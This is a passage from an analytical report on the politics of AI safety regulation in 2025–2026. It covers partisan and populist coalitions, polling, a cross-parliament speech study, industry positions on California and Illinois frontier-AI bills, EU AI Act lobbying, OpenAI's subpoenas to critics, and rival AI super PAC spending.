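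Trump signed an order for voluntary review on 2 June, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The order is weak evidence that the letter worked, because officials were already drafting such an order before the letter appeared, and the letter called for compulsory approval. The White House was also divided. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, had suggested licensing AI models as the government licenses drugs, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him.

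The rift grew more visible in September. Trump attacked the idea of AI guardrails, and *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026) reports that some Republicans in Congress followed his lead. But after he called AI's dangers a "hoax", more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). By October, Politico was describing Senator Josh Hawley's campaign against AI as a sign of a schism, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). However, the lawmakers who spoke to MS NOW are a small part of the party in Congress, and they may not vote for a bill even though they take the risks seriously.

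Populists use the language of religion and class to make safety arguments. Allen argues that transhumanism should alarm Christians because it places human invention above God's creation. In *AI loses a Dallas debate*, Smith (2026) describes attending a debate where Allen called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" that had broken out and invaded other companies. A safety researcher would call the same events a loss of control. Allen's phrase makes the danger familiar to a hard-right audience, but progressive allies of the safety movement would find it hard to repeat.

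Class appeals can also discourage conservatives from joining. In 2025 the activist Charlie Kirk argued that white-collar workers, who increasingly vote Democratic, would lose their jobs to AI first, while manual workers would probably be spared. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) quotes him saying that elites had been smug about their economic security. A listener who accepts this argument has less reason to ally with a union of office workers.

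Leicht warns safety advocates against driving technology investors and populists too far apart. He argues that the investors lose influence as AI becomes more salient, because few voters share their priorities. If populists replaced them, the White House and congressional Republicans would agree more closely, and outsiders could no longer exploit their disagreements. He also expects populists to understand the technology less well. Leicht acknowledges that someone who mainly wants to slow AI down might accept that drawback.

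### The charge that critics serve China

Opponents of regulation accuse AI's critics of helping China. This can be a prediction that rules will slow American companies and let Chinese ones overtake them, which doesn't question anyone's loyalty. Trump gave this reason for postponing the May order. The prediction is stronger for some rules than for others, because a voluntary test before release would delay a company far less than a ban on advanced models.

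The harsher version is that China is behind the criticism. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir, told the Dallas audience that "psyops from China" were driving complaints about AI. Allen replied that the claim rested partly on a report on X describing 200 accounts whose posts few people had seen. Even if the Chinese government ran all 200 accounts, that would show only that it tried to influence Americans, not that it succeeded. Posts that so few people saw can't explain worries shared by about half of American adults. Like the effective altruist label, the charge draws conservatives' attention to who is behind an idea rather than whether the idea is right.

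### Whether opinion is dividing by party

Wedges of this kind work best when voters are already divided by party on an issue, but Democrats and Republicans worry about AI at similar rates. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Later surveys on rules and risks found modest gaps between the parties. The table adds surveys reported by Fox News, Transformer, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram and Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran two of them.

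| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Want regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% | Transformer |
| Put protecting the public before innovation | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
| Think AI will threaten humanity's future | 60% | 53% | Cobb County Courier |
| Support a formal review process for AI models | 76% | 64% | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |

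Majorities of both parties favour rules in all three questions on the subject. The largest gap between the parties, 12 points, is on the most specific proposal. That question was put to about 1,000 likely voters, so the figures for each party could easily be several points off. The gap still suggests that the parties agree somewhat less when a question is about a particular government power than when it is about general concern.

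*Poll* (2026), a news report, describes a similar mixture of views among Trump voters, who were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's voters but doubted that the industry should develop without safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, concluded that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation.

The trend suggests that AI may not stay out of party politics. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew (2025). Since 2023 the Republican share has fallen by 9 points while the Democratic share has risen. The near tie of 2025 may therefore be temporary, with Democrats becoming the more concerned party. A later Fox News survey found that strong worry had risen by 10 points among Democrats over two years, compared with 7 points among all voters.

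Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI companies have already diverged. In the Axios Harris poll, as reported by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also have better reputations among Republicans. Anthropic, new to the poll in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point.

People also divide much more sharply along party lines when a question names politicians. ScienceBlog describes a survey that asked whether Harris or Trump would do better on various issues. The partisan gap on AI regulation was 65 points, the smallest of any issue tested, compared with 75 on immigration. Twenty-four percent of respondents thought the two would do about the same on AI. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, took this as a sign that the public was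 waiting to see what politicians would do.

A party-cue experiment could directly measure how far Republican support for model testing would drop if voters came to see it as a Democratic policy. Researchers show everyone the same proposal, tell some participants at random which party supports it, and compare the answers. In a well-known example, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) asked students about generous and strict welfare policies. When he told them which policy their party backed, they tended to support it even if its content went against their ideology. Experiments like this on AI safety rules are hard to find, so nobody can say with confidence how large the drop would be. Cohen's result may not carry over to AI, because welfare was already a long-established party issue when he ran his study. People who have thought less about an issue may rely more on their party's position,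 or they may not care enough to follow it.

Politicians already give partisan cues about AI. Weigel quotes the Democratic senator Chris Murphy saying that the AI industry controls the Trump White House, which turns a complaint about companies into one about Republicans. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that local Republican officials consistently supported regulation less than Democratic ones did in 2022 and 2023, though by 2023 most of the Republicans supported it too.

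The 2026 elections strengthened the association between AI regulation and Democrats. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) reports that Democrats won four Republican districts where supporters of regulation had concentrated their campaign.

### Party conflict in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) shows how parties in other countries divide when they debate AI and jobs. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model identified the 5,317 speeches that dealt with AI and work, about 0.35 percent of the total, and classified what each speaker feared, hoped for and proposed. In a main check on 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech was relevant 97.8 percent of the time.

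Chueri and Törnberg found that enabling AI through investment and support for adoption made up 55.2 percent of the responses that speakers proposed. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for people who lose their jobs 2.3 percent. Earlier automation researchers had predicted a debate about compensation, but Chueri and Törnberg expected it to be less prominent than enabling or regulating AI. Most parties supported training, so the main conflict was over whether governments should speed AI up or restrain it.

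That conflict largely followed the familiar division between left and right:

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine speeches in ten | Regulation |
| Greens | Leaning towards threat | Split between regulation and enabling |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enabling |
| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | Opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent | Enabling |
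| Radical right | Opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent | Enabling |

The study in the last row covers radical-right parties, whose politicians have a motive to attack AI because workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them. In parliament, though, they mostly talk like mainstream conservatives, about competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. Bannon and Allen have evidently persuaded some American conservatives to treat AI as a threat, but they have few counterparts in these parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that talk of national strength fits the parties' usual language better than talk of protecting workers.

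The study covers speeches about work, so its findings may have little bearing on catastrophic risk. Copyright and the creative industries were the most common topic among speakers who called for regulation, at 36.1 percent of that category. A radical-right party could favour the use of AI in offices and still want the government to test whether models can help people make biological weapons. Parliamentary speeches also leave out broadcasters and activists, who have led the populist campaign in the United States.

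Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour enabling it, even after controlling for party family, country and year. They do not claim that being in office causes this difference. It may, because a governing party has to answer for economic growth, and Republican concern about AI fell over the period when Trump returned to the White House. If office does have this effect in the United States, part of the emerging gap between the parties could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

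## How AI companies divide and combine over safety rules

AI companies have split over safety rules too, though not by party. A company's position depends largely on what a rule would cost it and its rivals, and on whether people could sue it for harm it cannot control. These factors vary between companies, so an amendment can win over one developer but not another.

### Who should want a rule for the largest developers

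Suppose that writing a safety plan, testing models and reporting incidents costs a company $10 million a year, whatever its size. That is 50 percent of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million, 2 percent for a developer that takes in $500 million and 0.05 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. If the rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-ups pay nothing, and companies just above the threshold pay the largest share of their revenue.

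A company's position also depends on how much safety work it already does. If a rule requires $10 million of such work a year, a large developer that already spends $9 million needs only $1 million more to comply, while a rival that spends $2 million needs $8 million more. The rule may benefit the large developer overall, because its rival can no longer save money by skipping tests. Supporting the rule can also improve the large developer's reputation with customers and regulators.

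Liability is hard to budget for. A company with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay for a $10 billion disaster faces an average cost of $10 million a year, but one such payment would bankrupt most companies. Developers that release open weights have less control over this risk, because anyone who downloads the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can change the model and run it without the developer's knowledge. A developer that keeps its weights closed can watch for misuse and cut off access.

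Finally, companies that operate nationwide want uniform rules. In this example, ten conflicting state laws could cost up to $100 million a year, but ten identical ones would cost little more than $10 million. A developer that would prefer no state laws may therefore support a bill in a second state that copies the first state's law.

If these assumptions hold, a law that binds only the largest developers will probably win support from those with closed weights and existing safety programmes, as long as it adds little liability. Large developers with open weights will probably oppose duties that continue after release. Exempt start-ups will probably be indifferent or mildly pleased.

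### Two California bills

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, so they make a good comparison. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes SB 1047 shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed it. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) covers both bills.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
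|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that pass a computing threshold and cost over $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to avoid critical harm, follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut models down | Publish and follow a safety plan, report critical incidents |
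| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who might train a covered model | No duties |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Developers in favour | Anthropic, with reservations; Elon Musk of xAI | Anthropic |
| Developers against | Google, Meta, OpenAI | No public opposition from OpenAI or Meta |
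| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed |

If a model's computing had cost $1 billion, its developer could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first offence under SB 1047, 100 times SB 53's maximum. SB 1047 reserved these penalties for limited circumstances, such as actual harm to people or property.

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 fits the prediction. It already had a safety programme, kept its weights closed and suggested amendments, some of which Wiener accepted. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Compliance costs alone cannot explain why OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, since both also had closed flagship models and could easily afford to comply.

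Many start-ups campaigned against SB 1047 alongside investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, although almost none could afford to train the $100 million models it targeted. Pluribus News reports that more than 150 people and organisations opposed the bill, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said venture capitalists had mobilised a network of AI companies.

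Many start-ups build products on other companies' models, which gave them their own reason to object. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly founding a start-up herself, argued that developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to shut down. A rule on large developers can therefore hurt small companies it doesn't cover. Investors have another reason to object, since they hope their companies will grow past the threshold.

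### Which changes moved which companies

During 2024 Wiener changed the standard in SB 1047 from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", removed criminal penalties for perjury, and limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controls. Anthropic moved to qualified support after these changes. Meta still opposed the bill, although the shutdown amendment should have helped it most because it could not recall the open weights it had released.

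The most likely remaining obstacle was developers' responsibility for what others did with their models. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*, the California Chamber of Commerce objects that the bill would have made developers liable for models others built on theirs. It exaggerates when it says developers had to guarantee safety, since the final text required reasonable care. It makes a better point when it asks whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if a stranger might later retrain it to help make weapons.

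SB 53 dropped the general duty of care, the shutdown duty and the checks on cloud customers. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, and Wiener had appealed directly to the major companies, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). These changes happened at the same time, so nobody can tell from California alone which mattered most.

One clause in SB 53 seems aimed at companies that want a national rule. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom for something similar, proposing that the state treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements. OpenAI did not oppose SB 53, but this was not an endorsement, since the company was still publicly arguing for nationwide rules over a patchwork.

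Wiener narrowed SB 53 further while it was before the legislature. He removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic announced its support in the last days of the session. In its letter, it praised disclosure over "prescriptive technical mandates" and said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. It also warned that, without the law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety. Its position matches that of the developer in the example that already spends $9 million.

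Despite these concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, an alliance of technology executives, still opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it again. Meta belongs to CCIA, so it could avoid a public fight while the trade association continued to oppose the bill.

The three groups objected, among other things, that SB 53 put its main duties only on developers with high revenue. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. Extending the duties would have raised costs for the large companies' smaller rivals, which makes the objection look self-interested. But Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on company size, and Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring smaller models.

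The committee's list of registered positions has 54 supporters and nine opponents, including those that wanted amendments, if Encode's three entries are counted as one. That is six to one in favour, a year after SB 1047 faced a majority of more than three to one against. Registering a position takes little effort, and the two tallies may have been counted differently, but the change is too large for these factors to explain all of it. A few small AI companies, such as Elicit, were among the supporters, as the argument about exempt start-ups would predict.

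Another veto was also less likely because the governor had commissioned the report that Wiener used, and companies have more reason to shape a bill than to fight it when they expect it to pass.

### Audits return in 2026

Illinois's law helps separate audits from the other changes. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that SB 315, signed in July 2026, borrows heavily from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but is the first law to require independent audits of frontier safety. The audits are annual, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that they begin in 2028. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

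OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315. Capitol News Illinois reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and drew only five no votes in the Senate, all from Republicans. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators that the federal government was well placed to lead but that her company was open to states coordinating. The Springfield Business Journal reports that TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

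Audits were therefore not an absolute obstacle for OpenAI, at least by 2026. Liability looks more important, since OpenAI had also backed a separate Illinois bill to protect developers from liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. A developer can budget for an annual audit but not for a disaster. But OpenAI's policy may simply have changed between 2024 and 2026, and a similar law in Illinois added less to its costs because SB 53 was already in force.

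Whether an audit requirement survives still depends on who lobbies in each state. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed one in the RAISE Act, but that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. In Illinois, the industry lobby opposed an audit requirement without the two developers whose opposition would have mattered most.

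California took a voluntary approach to outside checks. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI models, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. An early draft of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. McNerney's office describes the final law as a flexible framework under a state agency, which also convenes working groups on safety standards. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). Companies had little reason to fight a scheme they could decline to join, though customers or insurers might later expect them to join.

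### Do large companies want stronger rules or weaker ones?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who lack expertise have to get it from companies with a stake in the rules.

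Critics disagree about what those companies want. Some accuse them of seeking rules that burden their rivals. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes a group called Freedom with AI, which described the bill as a bid for "regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models". Chamber of Progress is itself a technology industry coalition, led by a former Google employee. R Street Institute makes a milder version of the argument using Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which some people support a rule because they profit from it and others support the same rule on moral grounds. The institute allows that such alliances need not be cynical.

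The record of SB 1047 counts against this accusation as a general theory. Google and OpenAI, both leading developers with closed models, fought the bill. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that much of the industry resisted even its baseline duties on a narrow class of models. The accusation is more plausible for Anthropic, which would have had less to change than some rivals. But Anthropic asked for a weaker version of the bill before supporting it, which a company trying to burden its competitors would be unlikely to do.

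The other accusation is that companies mostly want weak rules or none. In 2024 Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy, and this was their main fear. They also worried that regulation would overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. The interviewees named these channels most often:

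| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying by companies and trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Gaining deference through prestige | 7 |
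| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

The counts measure how many experts mentioned each channel, and a widely noticed channel may still have little effect. The interviews also predate SB 53 and the large company-funded super PACs. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and funding AI research independently of the companies.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) also examines agenda-setting, and argues that companies can use safety work to avoid binding rules. Its main example is evaluations, which test what a model can do. A company promises to add safeguards if its tests reveal a dangerous ability, and calls those tests rigorous. When legislators propose a law, the company says the science of testing is too young to write into law and needs more research. That research then makes the voluntary promises look more credible.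 OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023, and Anthropic made the same point when it asked for changes to SB 1047. Companies also help fund this research through grants to academics.

A company can have a commercial reason for saying something true, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests fail or that the companies are insincere. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, also called the science behind SB 1047 underdeveloped. If she was right, writing particular tests into law could have locked in bad ones.

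Yew and Judge's critics can also point to the later SB 53, which made voluntary safety plans enforceable, so self-regulation turned out to be a step towards law in California. But the law leaves each company to set its own danger thresholds, which supports Yew and Judge's point that industry practice shapes what legislators consider. *California’s newly signed AI law*, a critical press report, criticizes SB 53 for neither specifying standards nor requiring independent verification. The Illinois audits partly address the second criticism, although they check each company against its own plan.

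Companies can also seek weak rules by asking legislators to regulate someone else. CalChamber wants laws to target harmful uses of AI rather than model development. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses this choice with a game in which one company creates a general model and specialists adapt it. The paper finds that a weak safety standard on the specialists alone can make the final product less safe. This can happen if the creator does less safety work because the law obliges the specialists to make up the difference. Suitable standards on both can improve safety and performance, because each side can count on the other to do its part. These results come from a theoretical model, but they cast doubt on the idea that regulating uses is always the cautious compromise.

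The federal comment process offers a partial test of whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses' comments cited less evidence overall than other comments of equal length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

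The finding weakens the claim that companies capture agencies through public comments alone, but it doesn't show that companies lack influence. Tran and colleagues counted citations rather than changes to rules, and they left out reports that commenters attached. A company that can get a private meeting also has less need to fill a public comment with references.

Fear of capture can also lead people to oppose a central regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes one for this reason and adds that AI companies would not be the only ones trying to capture it, since lawyers, doctors and teachers could use it to protect their work from automation. Private verifiers also have a conflict of interest, though, if the companies they assess choose and pay them. Yew and Judge compare this problem to that of credit-rating agencies, which banks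 paid to rate their own bonds.

### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

Companies have mostly asked for weaker or narrower rules in the European Union's AI Act. Yew and Judge record that Google, responding to an early draft in 2021, asked the EU to make clear that the law did not cover open-source software. The final Act exempts much open-source AI, but not systems that it bans or classes as high-risk. OpenAI lobbied against treating its GPT models as inherently high-risk, which the forum post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* cites as an attempt to escape strict duties. The final Act gave general-purpose models a separate set of obligations. These outcomes do not prove that lobbying worked, because open-source developers and academics wanted exemptions too.

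Ownership and nationality also mattered. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both far smaller than their American rivals, had pressed for lighter rules. European governments thus had an interest in protecting their own companies as well as restraining foreign ones.

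The EU then left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the Act. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations could take part in the drafting. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, reported in 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, while civil society groups were mostly limited to large online meetings where they had little chance to speak.

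Consulting developers more closely made practical sense because they had the technical knowledge and would have to carry out the Code. Their role in carrying it out also gave them bargaining power, because a voluntary code that nobody signs is useless. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal shows that access to the drafting did not guarantee every company a text it liked.

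A different group of companies campaigned to delay the EU AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Most of these companies use AI in their products or operations and do not build frontier models. Within days a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The version adopted in 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

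The companies got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring and medical devices, but the duties on general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025. It is hard to say how far the letter caused the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late and the American government was pressing the EU to relax its technology rules. The European case still shows that a coalition for weaker rules can draw much of its strength from companies that buy AI.

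### OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

Most of this lobbying targeted legislators and officials. In 2025 OpenAI also used Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop its restructuring as a way to demand information from groups that had criticised it. It sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits, according to NBC News, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the watchdog group The Midas Project. All three registered support for SB 53, and Encode was one of its sponsors.

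Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy brought subpoenas to his home in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted documents about the bill and his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

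Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. He said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, a competitor. He also said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Encode and The Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's money and its contacts with Musk. It is less convincing as a reason to request messages about SB 53, since a state bill on safety plans had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Some people inside the company were also uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

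The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which passed the following month. The recipients still had to spend time and pay legal fees, which is a much heavier burden for an organisation with a few employees than for OpenAI. Other small groups may also hesitate to join a coalition if doing so could expose their private messages, whether or not OpenAI meant to discourage them.

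## Election spending by rival AI political committees

In 2026, leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund rival networks of super PACs, which mostly buy advertising for or against candidates. This spending can help decide who becomes a legislator, whereas the campaign groups that OpenAI subpoenaed can only try to persuade legislators.

### What election money can do to a coalition

A committee that wants to stop AI safety bills can help elect people who already oppose them. It can support legislators who have no firm view, hoping they will stay neutral or at least listen to its lobbyists. Or it can spend heavily against one sponsor of a safety bill to deter other legislators from sponsoring one.

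Deterrence, if it works, is by far the cheapest way for a committee to reduce the number of legislators willing to sponsor a bill. Suppose 50 legislators might sponsor it, and defeating each one costs $8 million. Defeating them all would cost $400 million. But if one defeat persuades 25 of the others not to sponsor the bill, the committee has removed 26 possible sponsors for about $300,000 each.

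These methods leave different evidence. If money elects allies, a committee's candidates should do better in close races than similar candidates who got no help. If it buys neutrality, legislators who received help should vote differently from unaided colleagues in similar districts. If it works by deterrence, legislators outside the targeted race should withdraw bills, weaken them or stop talking about the subject. Because deterrence depends on fear of a campaign, the result of the original race does not show whether it worked.

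Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, is the model for combining these tactics. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, it builds up a huge fund, punishes candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supports allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake's network spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had criticised crypto. He lost, and the next year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Fear of Fairshake's spending may explain those votes, but so may the new president's support for the law. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026, a year in which Fairshake spent $166 million.

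### The committees and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker, the network copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it. Leading the Future's lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centres in October 2026.

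Separate arms let the network work in both parties without asking Republicans to welcome help from a group that also elects Democrats. The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats.

Four people gave about 93 percent of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed found in the super PACs' reports to the Federal Election Commission. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together.

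Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. It supports transparency and stronger oversight of AI. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Most of the two PACs' money comes from Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

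Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the rules, disclosed that it had given the non-profit $20 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the company barred the use of its donation to influence federal elections. The donation can still help the network's election work, because a group with $20 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's staff also gave money without this condition. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and his employees gave nearly two-thirds of the $4.9 million that the network's bipartisan super PAC raised.

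The two networks are closer on policy than their competing ads suggest. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, both support some guardrails and agree that children need protection online. Both are also enthusiastic about AI.

The Guardrails Alliance is a smaller super PAC that distrusts the whole industry. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026 with support from technology workers, the Working Families Party and the American Federation of Teachers. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026) reports that it had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million. But its first FEC filing showed nearly $400,000 in cash, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The larger figure may have included pledges or money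 held by an affiliated non-profit.

The Guardrails Alliance could not match Leading the Future's spending, so it planned to draw public attention to that spending. Adam Green, a board member of the alliance's non-profit, told The American Prospect that the aim was to "turn their volume from an asset to a liability". He also thought Anthropic was poorly placed to criticise AI money in elections because it was an AI company itself.

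### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who once worked for the data company Palantir, wrote the state's RAISE Act. The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. In 2026 Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary on 23 June would in effect decide the election.

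Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million opposing one candidate, while Public First's Democratic arm spent about $15 million supporting him. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, spent another $3.5 million in support, and the Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000. Together, these three supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, not counting spending by the candidates and other groups.

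Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. The result gained Leading the Future little if it wanted an ally in the seat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. The defeat did prevent a legislator who understands the technology and had already passed a law on it from entering Congress. Even so, White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member was unlikely to have much effect on AI regulation. She thought a major aim of both networks was to send a message to other candidates.

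It is also unclear whether the advertisements caused Bores' defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him to within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is on Bores' side of the debate, and his explanation leaves out the $15 million that Public First spent. A little-known candidate with that much support would probably have risen in the polls anyway. And in a race that close, $8 million of attacks could have changed the result.

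The consequences for Leading the Future are clearer. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI employees, NDTV Profit reports. The donation would have been three times what the network had spent against Bores. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

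### Why the spending totals disagree

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things. The narrowest count covers independent expenditures, which pay for messages that openly urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate. Super PACs must report these expenditures to the FEC.

| What the figure counts | Leading the Future | Public First |
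|---|---|---|
| Money raised, according to the network | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Midterm spending, as reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in FEC records | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |

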